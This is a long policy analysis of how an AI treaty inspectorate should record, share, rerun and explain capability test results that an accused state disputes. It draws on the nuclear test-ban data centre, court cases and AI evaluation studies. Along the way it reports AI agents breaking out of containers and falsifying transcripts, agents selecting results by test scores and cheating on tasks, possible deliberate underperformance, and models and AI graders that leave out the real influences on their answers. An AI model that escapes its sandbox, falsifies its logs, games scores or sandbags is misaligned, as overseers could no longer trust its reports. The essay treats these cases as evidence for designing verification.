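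Agents that summarise other agents' work can also adopt those agents' point of view. METR's investigators used AI agents to study the Hugging Face attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and often accepted the attacking agents' perspective uncritically. An agent drafting the report on State A might likewise accept the tested model's claim that it had broken into a network.

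### Runs that the report leaves out

If the inspectorate runs the test several times and reports only the worst result for State A, it will overstate what the model can do. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, one run of 200 tasks would produce 116 or more successes about 1.4% of the time. The chance that at least one run reaches 116 is about 13% with ten runs and about 51% with 50 runs.

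This can happen without bad faith. A testing agent might restart attempts that it took for technical failures. If it restarted 32 of the 100 failed attempts, and half of those succeeded the second time, the score would rise from 50% to 58%.

Luo and colleagues found that agents may choose in this way without being told to. They gave each of two systems five versions of an experiment, ranked by how well the resulting model did on its training and validation data (the data used to build and tune it). The systems should have used these results to choose which version to pursue or report. The researchers then swapped the final test scores so that the lowest-ranked version had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose that version 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

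Excluding attempts after a test can greatly change its result. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon without them. According to R&D World, this raised the estimate from 11.3 to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide partly because excluding those attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

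The inspectorate should number each run before it starts and record why any run stopped or was excluded. State A should also receive the transcripts of excluded runs, since it cannot judge a reason such as "technical failure" without them.

### How the test-ban treaty shares its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring system already works. Stations around the world record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and send the recordings to a data centre in Vienna run by the treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO.

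Computer programs at the centre combine the recordings into lists of events, mostly earthquakes. They produce a first list after one hour, a fuller one after four hours and a third after six. The CTBTO describes this stage as entirely automatic. Human analysts then correct the third list, remove false events and search for missed ones. The centre aims to publish the result, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, within ten days, or within two days once the treaty is in force.

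The analysts change the automatic results a great deal. In *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, Qorbani, Wang and colleagues count about 1,270,000 events in the third automatic list between June 1999 and May 2023. The analysts' list contains 945,000, of which 760,000 met the stricter standard for the bulletin.

Analysts add events as well as remove them, so the difference between the first two totals understates their work. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, found that analysts added 167,966 events between January 2010 and November 2022. These made up 27% of the analysts' list, or 36% by a second way of counting. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, give a lower share, 17–21%, for events that analysts added by scanning the recordings.

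If the 27% applied to the whole period, the analysts kept only about 690,000 of the automatic events and removed roughly 580,000, or 46%. Analysts commonly remove an event because a detection was invalid or because fewer than three seismic stations recorded the event, according to Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues.

Most of the added events are small, but one that Wang and colleagues examined, near the coast of Chile, had a magnitude of 4.4. That is larger than the 4.1 the CTBTO measured for North Korea's first nuclear test. Eight seismic stations detected the Chilean event, and the first automatic list included it. The second and third lists did not, and an analyst had to put it back. An inspectorate should keep its intermediate results because a program can produce a correct result and then drop it at a later step.

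Member states can obtain the raw recordings and both the automatic and reviewed event lists, and the centre gives them software to do their own analysis. Scientists can also request data. Under the treaty, the states make the final judgement about what caused an event.

The centre uses a program to screen out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear. According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, the program screens out about 32% of events, has too little data to assess 19%, and does not consider the 35% that are below magnitude 3.5. The remaining 14% are not screened out, but that does not mean the centre thinks they were nuclear explosions.

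An AI inspectorate would declare a breach itself, which the data centre does not do, so State A would have a stronger claim to the raw data than a state has under the test-ban treaty. State A would also have fewer other records to check the finding against. A government that distrusts the Vienna data can compare it with recordings from its own seismometers, but only the inspectorate will have a record of its 200 attempts.

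### Why AI records are harder to share

A transcript of a hacking test may contain working attack code, held-out tasks and the secrets of the company that built the model, whereas a recording of an earthquake contains little that anyone wants to hide. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and controlled access to protect the sensitive material.

How much to redact depends on who will read the transcript. State A's government can probably get its own model to write the attack code again, so withholding the code from State A achieves little. Sending the unredacted transcript to every other treaty member would be much more dangerous and also expose the model's reasoning to foreign competitors. The accused state should therefore see more than the other members, whereas the test-ban treaty gives every member the same data.

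The held-out tasks are an exception and should stay within the confidentiality ring. The reasoning of the inspectorate's own agents may be another. If a company in a rival country built the underlying model, that company may worry that State A would train on the reasoning. The inspectorate should get the company's agreement to disclosure within the ring before using the model. Otherwise it could end up relying on evidence it has no permission to share, as the IAEA did with Iran.

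Anyone who redacts a record should have to disclose the redaction. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, but METR could state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A treaty could require the inspectorate to mark the location and length of each redaction, give the reason for it, and let an expert in the confidentiality ring compare the redacted copy with the original.

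### Keeping the records trustworthy

State A needs to know that nobody changed the records after the test. The inspectorate could use a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes the time and a short cryptographic code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one in the next entry. If the inspectorate sends State A the latest code every few minutes during the test, it cannot secretly rewrite the whole log later.

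A custody record should list everyone who held or copied the files, including the holders of State A's own copy, with times and codes.

A tamper-evident log doesn't help if the original entry was false, because it preserves whatever was recorded. In the Hugging Face case, some of the agents that falsified their transcripts had broken out of their containers, the isolated environments meant to hold them, and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

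The inspectorate therefore needs a second recorder on a machine that neither the tested model nor the testing agents can reach. If the transcript shows the model opening a password file but the target machine has no record of it, the experts can investigate that discrepancy.

A more ordinary problem is that records can have gaps. The transcripts METR received lacked timestamps for individual actions, and most were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had restarted. A treaty could bar counting an attempt as a success if a gap in its transcript covers the moment when the model supposedly succeeded.

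### Searching millions of lines

METR's investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis in six days. At the same rate, analyzing State A's 200 attempts would cost about $60,000, which any state with an advanced model could afford. State A's experts would have to run their search agents on isolated computers so that no outside company received the transcripts.

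CAISI's tool is one model for the search. According to NIST, several AI reviewers read each transcript together with its score and the intended solution. For each problem a reviewer suspects, it gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. The tool then combines the reviewers' scores. State A's objections should also cite message numbers so the inspectorate can check them quickly.

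However, AI reviewers miss many flaws. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scanners with human graders. A scanner built on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the transcripts in which the model could see the answer and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound ones. A scanner built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the transcripts with a broken tool. Newer models may do better.

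At the 70% rate, a scanner would find about 11 of State A's 16 false successes and also flag 16 of the 100 genuine ones. Removing only those 11 would leave State A at 52.5%, still over the limit. Its experts would have to work out what the 11 had in common and look for the same fault in the other successes.

They should also read some of the transcripts that no scanner flagged. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if people read about 75 transcripts and find no flaw, they can rule out a flaw rate above 5%, assuming they notice 80% of flaws. If State A's experts read a random 75 of the 116 successes and found nothing wrong, it would be very unlikely that 16 of them were false.

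## When should the tests be rerun, and by whom?

State A should get a rerun of all or part of the evaluation if chance could explain its score or the records show that something went wrong during the test. A neutral laboratory should do the rerun on a sealed copy of the model. Both sides should agree beforehand on how many runs to do and how to combine the results. Otherwise, either side could keep asking for tests until it gets the score it wants.

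### Why the same model gets different scores

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each at random from several likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest token, the same prompt can produce different answers. This happens because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide the work and how many requests they process together, and a rounding difference can change which token ranks as likeliest.

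Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models with two harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different solutions. One model solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

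Results for individual tasks are even less stable. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. If State A's model was reported to have solved task 73 but fails it in a rerun, the failure alone does not show that the original result was wrong.

Some tests give much steadier results. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each of its models on a range of benchmarks, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Results varied most on small benchmarks, such as one with 100 questions. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model scored 73.3% and then 86.7% under identical settings, apparently on only 15 tasks.

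Changing the harness can matter more than repeating the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of drug research tasks, the choice of harness moved scores by about five points, roughly as much as the gain from one version of Claude Opus to the next.

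### What happened when governments tested the same models

In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested the same three models on the same office and customer-service tasks. The institutes shared their scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own harness and test environment (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). On Singapore's six scenarios, one model handled 35 of 60 runs (58%) correctly and safely in Singapore's set-up, but only 21 (35%) in South Korea's.

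Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The institutes agreed almost exactly on how safely this model behaved, so nearly all of the difference came from whether it completed the tasks correctly. Their set-ups differed in several ways, including how the model talked to a simulated user, and the results do not show which of these caused the gap. If a second laboratory tested State A's model with its own harness and got 35%, the inspectorate's 58% would be in doubt, but nobody would know yet which figure was more accurate.

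Testers can find out why their results differ by comparing code and logs, as three institutes did in an earlier exercise. In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a test of school mathematics, and their scores differed by more than five points. They traced the gap to how each team's software read the answers and how long it let the model write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction.

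The three institutes also got different scores on a reading test (73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%), mainly because they had deliberately given the model different instructions. Debugging would not settle which instructions a treaty should use.

In a larger exercise in 2025, two models ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A rerun on repaired machines could therefore raise State A's score.

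### Rescoring, repeating and using fresh tasks

People may mean three different things by a rerun, and each exposes different errors.

| Method | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring the old records | A lenient or inconsistent grader | Anything that went wrong during the attempts |
| Repeating the same tasks | Lucky attempts, temporary faults and, once someone corrects them, wrong settings | Broken tasks and an unrepresentative draw from the task bank |
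| Testing on fresh tasks | An unrepresentative draw and faults in the original tasks | A grader or harness that makes the same mistakes on every task |

Rescoring should normally come first, because it uses up no tasks and needs no access to the model. If a better grader finds the 16 false successes, State A may not need a rerun. If the records show that the model had the wrong tools on 30 tasks, the laboratory can correct the tools and repeat those tasks.

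Repeating all 200 tasks can make a score look more certain than it is. A model tends to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so its score changes less than it would on a new set. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, but it would have been about 2.1 with a fresh random draw of 500 tasks each time. If State A's model scored 57% on the same 200 tasks, that result would provide little evidence about whether those tasks were typical of the bank.

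### State A's second run

Suppose a laboratory tests State A's model on 200 fresh tasks from the same bank, and the model solves 104 of them, or 52%. Two fair tests of the same model would differ by at least six points about 23% of the time, so both runs could be free of mistakes, and the new score does not prove State A's claim that the first was wrong.

Whether State A is in breach now depends on how the inspectorate combines the runs. Suppose the treaty requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the 50% limit.

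| Rule | Score | 95% interval | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first run counts | 58% | 51.2–64.8% | Yes |
| Only the latest run counts | 52% | 45.1–58.9% | No |
| The runs are pooled | 55% | 50.1–59.9% | Yes |

The pooled interval begins only just above 50%. With 103 successes in the second run instead of 104, it would begin at 49.9%. The table uses the simplest formula, and a more cautious standard method, Clopper–Pearson, also puts the lower end just below 50%. Once both sides know the scores, each will have a reasonable statistical argument for the rule that suits it. The treaty therefore has to fix the rule, including the formula, before the first test.

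Pooling the two runs is usually the best rule because it uses all the evidence. It would be wrong if State A had obtained the rerun by showing that the first test was faulty, because the faulty results would still count. The reviewers should decide whether to discard the first run before anyone sees the second score. Pooling also assumes that the second run uses new tasks, because 200 tasks attempted twice provide less information than 400 different ones.

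An accused state could also abuse reruns by asking for several and relying on the lowest score. Suppose the model's true success rate is 55%, which puts State A in breach. In any one run of 200 tasks, the model has about a 9% chance of scoring 50% or less. If State A may choose the lowest score from five runs, that chance rises to about 37%. If the inspectorate pools all five runs instead, the chance that the combined score is 50% or less is below 0.1%.

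A single larger rerun is often better than several small ones. With 400 tasks in total, a model that truly solves 55% has only about an even chance of producing an interval entirely above the limit. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 800 tasks. But if the first score had been 180 out of 200, random variation could not plausibly explain it, and State A should have to point to a fault before it gets a rerun.

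### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

A federal court in Texas has considered a case about scores that nobody could check. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly on a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from students' test results. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores.

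When the teachers' union sued, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that even the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. The school district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

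The court relied on *Banks v. FAA*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had a chance "to test on their own behalf". The Texas court applied the same principle to the teachers and let their procedural claim proceed. It never made a final ruling because the district settled, agreeing to stop using the scores and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

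The teachers had constitutional rights that State A lacks, but the court's solution to the secrecy problem would suit a treaty. The court reasoned that if secret algorithms make due process impossible, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy of relying on them, and it did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. An inspectorate could likewise keep its tasks secret from everyone outside the testing team, but then it should not be able to base a finding of breach on them.

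The court also treated a score's accuracy and whether it measured good teaching as separate questions, and State A should do the same. It called a score accurate if SAS had followed its own method with the right data and working software. The district won on the second question because the US Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. A rerun mainly tests accuracy in the court's sense, not whether the tasks measure hacking.

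A changed score would be easier to interpret in a teacher's case than in State A's. If SAS recalculated a teacher's score from the same data and got a different number, there would have to be a mistake somewhere. State A's model can score 116 in one run and 104 in the next without any mistake.

### What a fair rerun needs

The laboratory must rerun the tests on the same model that was tested first. Before the first test, State A and the inspectorate should each hash the weights and check that their hashes match. They should then put an encrypted copy in guarded storage, with a key that works only if both sides take part. Without this copy, State A could train the banned ability out of its model and submit the weaker version. The laboratory should hash the copy again before the rerun.

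A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but the model may still behave differently on another system. Cankaya lists what someone would need in order to reproduce a model's output exactly:

- the type of chip
- the weights, in the number format that the model used
- how the chips divided the work
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

The inspectorate should record all of this during the first test. An operator could then replay an attempt token by token to check whether State A's model produced the transcript. A replay would also reproduce any lucky guess, so it cannot replace a new run. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay only on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

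Both sides also need to agree on the harness. If the dispute is about whether the result was due to chance, the laboratory should use the original harness, since a new one could also change the scores. If the harness was faulty, the laboratory should correct the fault and change nothing else.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to measure the model itself, because a harness can change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score. This approach would suit a treaty that limits what a model *can* do, but the treaty would have to say whether the average or the highest score counts. Taking the highest score from five harnesses, like taking the highest from five runs, makes a finding of breach more likely.

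State A could have a right to one rerun when the first interval comes close to the limit, and to further reruns only if it identifies a specific fault. The inspectorate would pay for the first rerun. State A would pay a deposit for any other and get it back if the laboratory confirmed the fault. Losing the tasks may well matter more than paying for the computing, because five reruns of 200 fresh tasks each would use up 1,000 that the inspectorate might want for other states.

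### Who should run it

**State A** can test its own copy immediately, and its engineers know the model best. It could use its results to show that a fault exists, for example that the model fails whenever a certain tool is missing. The results are weaker evidence of a low score, because State A chooses the tasks and could run them 50 times and submit only the lowest result. It would also learn the held-out tasks if the inspectorate let it use them.

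The inspectorate already has the tasks and the harness, so it can rerun a test quickly. This is enough when a machine crashed or the network failed. It is a poor way to find a mistake in the inspectorate's methods, because the same team would probably repeat it.

A third laboratory is the best choice for a serious dispute, though it would have to protect both State A's weights and the inspectorate's tasks. It should rerun the tests first with the inspectorate's harness, to see whether it can reproduce the score, and then with its own. If both runs put the model clearly over the limit, State A will find it hard to blame the inspectorate's software. If the results disagree, the laboratory should compare the logs, as the three national institutes did in 2024, before anyone relies on either score.

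The national institutes have much of the relevant experience, but each belongs to a government, so a rival state would probably not accept it as neutral. The treaty members should therefore approve a list of laboratories before a dispute arises, as chemical weapons inspectors do for split samples.

### Could secure hardware or a mathematical proof replace trust?

Scher and Thiergart's suggestion of running evaluations in a sealed part of the chip could also help with reruns, because the chip can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. A laboratory could use this to show that it had run the sealed model with the agreed harness. The slowdown is modest. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that protection slowed one widely used Nvidia chip by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

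Everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer, but Cankaya doubts that rival states ever would, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding parts, in a way that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He proposes using at least three computers from separate supply chains. State A would trust one, the inspectorate another and a third party the last. The computers would all do the same calculation in a sealed room at State A's data centre, and a result would leave the room only if their answers matched. The design is still a working draft.

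A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted chip. It lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. In the usual procedure, described in *zkComposer* (2026), the model's owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, runs the model, and returns the answer with a proof that those weights produced it. State A could then run its own model and prove that it had not substituted a weaker one, while keeping the weights secret.

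Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model:

| Model size | Reported cost of a proof |
|---|---|
| 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| 13 billion | 803 seconds on one chip, for 2,048 tokens |
| 400 billion | About 72 times as long, per chip, as the model normally takes to read the same text |

The first and last figures come from *FlashProve-Next*, and the 13-billion figure comes from Cankaya. The 7-billion figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also presents a much faster method. It takes milliseconds, but checks only part of the calculation and reveals some of the weights.

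Attempts at agent tests are long, averaging about 430,000 tokens in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments. If proving time grew in proportion to length, a single chip would need about two days to prove one such attempt at the rate for a 13-billion-parameter model. State A has 200 attempts, probably by a much larger model, but it could prove a random sample of the steps instead of all of them. By Cankaya's calculation, 300 correct proofs would show with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the steps were false. *Beyond Training* (2026) still classes these proofs as needing research and development, and none of the four vendors it studied sells them.

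The version of the model in the proof may also differ slightly from the real one, because most of these systems need simpler arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* describes one system in which the simplified model's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's only about 85% of the time. In a long task, small early differences can lead to different solutions, so the proof might cover a noticeably different run.

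Even an exact proof that took little compute would establish only that a given model produced a given output from a given input. It would not show that the task was sound, that the grader was right, or that State A had submitted its most capable model, and it could not rule out that the model had failed on purpose. If State A could choose the random seed, it could run the test many times and submit a proof of only the lowest score, so the seed should come from a public source that neither side controls.

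The proof would also protect only State A's secrets. State A has to run each task through its model to produce the proof, so it would see all 200 held-out tasks.

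## What should a human inspector have to explain?

A named inspector should have to explain to State A how the records show that each disputed attempt succeeded, and why 116 successes amount to a breach. Nobody can yet reliably explain why the tested model behaved as it did, but State A will rarely need that explanation. The inspector should not rely on the reasons AI agents write down for their decisions, because experiments show that those reasons often leave out factors that changed the agent's answer.

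### Three questions about attempt 73

Suppose State A disputes attempt 73, in which its model allegedly took over a simulated mail server. A request from State A for an explanation could mean any of three things.

| State A's question | Can a human answer it today? | Does State A need the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model act as it did? | Only in part, because the records show what it did but not reliably why | Rarely |
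| Why did the testing agents count the attempt as a success? | A person may be unable to say what drove an AI grader, but can check whether its verdict was right | Yes |
| Why does the inspectorate treat the overall result as a breach? | Yes | Yes |

The model's reasons for trying a particular password don't matter under a treaty that limits how many tasks it can solve, unless the inspectorate claims that the model failed other tasks on purpose. The inspectorate should then have to provide evidence beyond the model's own statements, such as proof that the model solves the same tasks in a different setting.

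If the grader is a simple program, an engineer can read the code and say exactly why attempt 73 passed. Nobody can do this with an AI grader, but an inspector can compare the record with the scoring rule and decide whether the attempt should have passed. State A needs this check more than an explanation of how the grader reached its verdict, because a grader can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

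Whether 116 successes amount to a breach depends on human choices, such as which tasks belong to the banned class, which attempts to exclude and how much margin of error to allow. The people who made those choices can explain them. If an inspector can say only that the system classified the result as a breach, the inspectorate has left a legal judgement to software.

### How often do models give the real reason?

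Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, if the model changes its answer, checking whether its output acknowledges using the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The hints included a user's supposed opinion and information about the grader. When a hint changed the answer, the output acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young describes found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

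A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. If the inspectorate left the private reasoning out of the transcripts, State A would not see many of them.

Even the full reasoning might not be enough. Suppose a leaked password produced 16 of the 116 successes, and the model mentioned the leak as rarely as the least open model in Young's study mentioned hints. Someone who looked only for such mentions would find about six of the 16, and the score would fall to 55%. At the rate of the most open model, they would find about 14, which still leaves State A at 51%. (The real rates could be quite different, since hacking a server is not much like answering an exam question.)

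AI graders can also give reasons that leave out what influenced their choice. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels without changing the text. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the "new" label, and Llama 3 70B chose it 37 points more often. Neither model mentioned the labels in its reasons.

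Two other models often mentioned the dates on factual questions, in 46% and 57% of cases, but the labels still influenced their judgments. All six models are now old, and the researchers used only 100 pairs of answers for each condition, so the exact figures may not apply to a current grader. An inspectorate would have to run the same test on its own grader.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to hint tests. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence, for instance when it checks its finished answer. A missing mention is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful, and a mention is weak evidence that the hint mattered. This objection makes the percentages from hint tests less certain, but it doesn't make stated reasons any more reliable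 as evidence against a state.

An inspector can use an agent's stated reasons to decide where to look. If the grader writes that the model opened the password file at message 412, the inspector can read message 412 and check the target machine's log. The log can then count as evidence, even if the grader's real reason was different. If the grader writes only that the model "showed a clear command of the network", the inspector has nothing to check and should give the sentence no weight. An apparent confession of cheating by the tested model deserves investigation, but the lack of a confession does not show that the model didn't cheat.

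The inspectorate can also make an AI grader's reasons more useful by requiring it to record the decisive messages before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a similar method with AI judges that compared summaries of documents. Each judge wrote notes citing particular passages, locked the notes, and then gave scores based on them. Irrelevant labels affected judges much less under this method than under ordinary instructions. The inspectorate should also hide which country built the model, since a grader has no need to know.

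State A's experts could question the grader too, but its answers would be new text and might have little to do with the original verdict. The experts would learn more by experimenting on the grader, for example by deleting the line in which the model claims success and checking whether the grader still passes the attempt.

### A refused phone contract

European Union law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal details equal weight, but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

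In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, whom the company had assessed, could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is meant to let people understand the reasons for a decision well enough to contest it. The company cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated. If the assessment it described to CK differed from the one it actually made, it must explain how it reached the actual one.

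The Court also decided that handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might instead tell CK how much the result would have changed if CK's personal data had been different.

State A could learn from an explanation of this kind which arguments could change the outcome. For example, the inspectorate might report that the score would fall from 58% to 53% if the grader accepted only successes that the target machine's log confirms, and to 49% if it also excluded tasks whose instructions contained a password. (These numbers are invented.) State A would still need the records to check the numbers. The Court likewise treated CK's right to see her data as separate from her right to an explanation.

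Under the ruling, a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this. As with secret tasks, an outsider could decide whether State A may see the grader's instructions.

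State A could not rely on the ruling itself, which interprets the General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation protects individuals and their personal data, and a record of a model breaking into a mail server is not normally personal data.

### When a true explanation is useless

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. An AI model explains only that the assets are over the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

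Arunkumar V tested 20 models on denied requests such as this one. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, an applicant who fixed everything cited would have been refused again. The strongest models gave usable explanations in 92–99% of cases with several reasons. But when a request had four or more independent reasons against it, six of nine runs with frontier or reasoning models fell below 80%.

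State A could find itself in the family's position. Suppose the inspectorate explains that 58% is over the limit, and State A spends its reply period proving that 16 successes were false. The inspectorate then answers that the model also broke into the computer running the test, which is a separate breach. To prevent this, the preliminary finding should list every independent ground, and the inspectorate should have to issue a new preliminary finding to add another.

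A reviewer who asks only whether each stated reason is true would miss the omission. When Arunkumar V asked AI judges this question, they approved nearly every explanation, but a strong judge could spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A reviewer of State A's case should similarly ask whether State A would overturn the finding by disproving everything in it.

### How states question each other's experts

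The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has had trouble with experts whom nobody could question. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina accused Uruguay of allowing mills to pollute a river on their border, and scientists addressed the Court as members of the two countries' legal teams. In *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, a speech he gave as the Court's president, Yusuf (2018) explains that neither the other side nor the judges can cross-examine experts who appear as counsel, so the experts' claims go untested.

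In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court said that people who give evidence based on their technical knowledge should testify as experts or witnesses, and that judges must determine the facts themselves. In a joint opinion, two dissenting judges called the Court's traditional methods "deficient" for assessing such complex scientific facts. The Court has since begun writing to governments before hearings, asking them to call their experts as witnesses. According to Yusuf, the practice of using experts as counsel seems to have ended.

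Australia's case against Japanese whaling shows how the newer procedure works. Japan was killing whales in the Antarctic under a treaty exception for scientific research, and Australia argued that the programme did not qualify. As the Court recounts in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), each government named its experts months before the hearings. The two sides exchanged their experts' full written statements, and each could respond in writing to the other's. At the hearings, each expert answered questions from their own side's lawyer, then the opposing lawyer, and finally the judges.

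Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian professor who had not designed the programme. He had written that his own calculations put Japan's planned sample sizes in the right range. Australia's Solicitor-General, Justin Gleeson, asked why those calculations were not in his report. According to the transcript, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2013), Walløe replied, "I do not really know how they have calculated the sample sizes," and said he had had to guess at Japan's assumptions. He thought his own calculations were on his desk in Norway.

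Gleeson then asked about the assumptions behind the sample sizes. Japan's plan used a 12-year period to calculate how many fin and humpback whales it needed, but a six-year period for minke whales. With the 12-year period and the same rate of change as for the other species, Japan's own table gave a sample of 18 minke whales, whereas the plan called for about 850. Walløe agreed that the table showed this, but objected that such small samples are unreliable in practice. He volunteered that he had never liked the plan for fin whales.

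The Court ruled against Japan in 2014. It found that the plan did not explain how the different periods fitted its aims, and that the evidence offered "scant" justification for the sample sizes. Gleeson's questions had exposed the same gaps, though they were not the only basis for the ruling. The Fisheries Agency of Japan later listed clear grounds for the sample size among the measures in its next research programme.

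### Who should appear for the inspectorate

Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so State A could not use the Court's procedure directly against an inspectorate. The AI treaty would have to create a similar procedure. It should require the inspector who signed the finding to appear and answer questions, along with whoever approved the scoring rule and the harness. An eminent outsider who has reviewed their work would be in Walløe's position. As the WTO ruling on the hormone experts implies, these people may explain their work but should not judge State A's objections to it. If State A relies on tests by its own engineers, they should have to answer questions too.

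The signing inspector cannot read every transcript. If each attempt were as long as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments, about 430,000 tokens, one transcript would take roughly 20 hours to read, and all 116 successes would take more than a year of full-time work. But if the grader has marked the decisive messages, the inspector might check each success against the target machine's log in 15 minutes, or 29 hours in total. This check should be the minimum before anyone signs.

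Those marked messages could still mislead the inspector. The model may appear to steal a password at message 412 when the harness had already given it the password at message 3. The inspector should also read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full, check a sample of the failures, and personally recalculate the score and its margin of error. Before the hearing, the inspector should read in full any transcript that State A disputes for a specific reason.

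State A's lawyers could then ask questions such as these:

| Question | What a good answer must contain | An inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What shows that the model took over the server in attempt 73? | A message number and the matching entry in the server's log | "The grader gave it a high confidence score." |
| Where did the model get the password? | The exact source, and whether the instructions or harness revealed it | "It worked it out." |
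| How many grader verdicts did you check, and how many did you reverse? | Both numbers, with the reason for each reversal | "We have a quality-control process." |
| Which successes depend only on the grader's opinion? | A list, and the score without them | "The grader is very accurate overall." |
| Why did you exclude these four attempts? | The rule, its date and the record of each fault | "They were technical failures." |
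| What score would have led you to find no breach? | A figure or formula fixed before the test | "We considered the evidence as a whole." |

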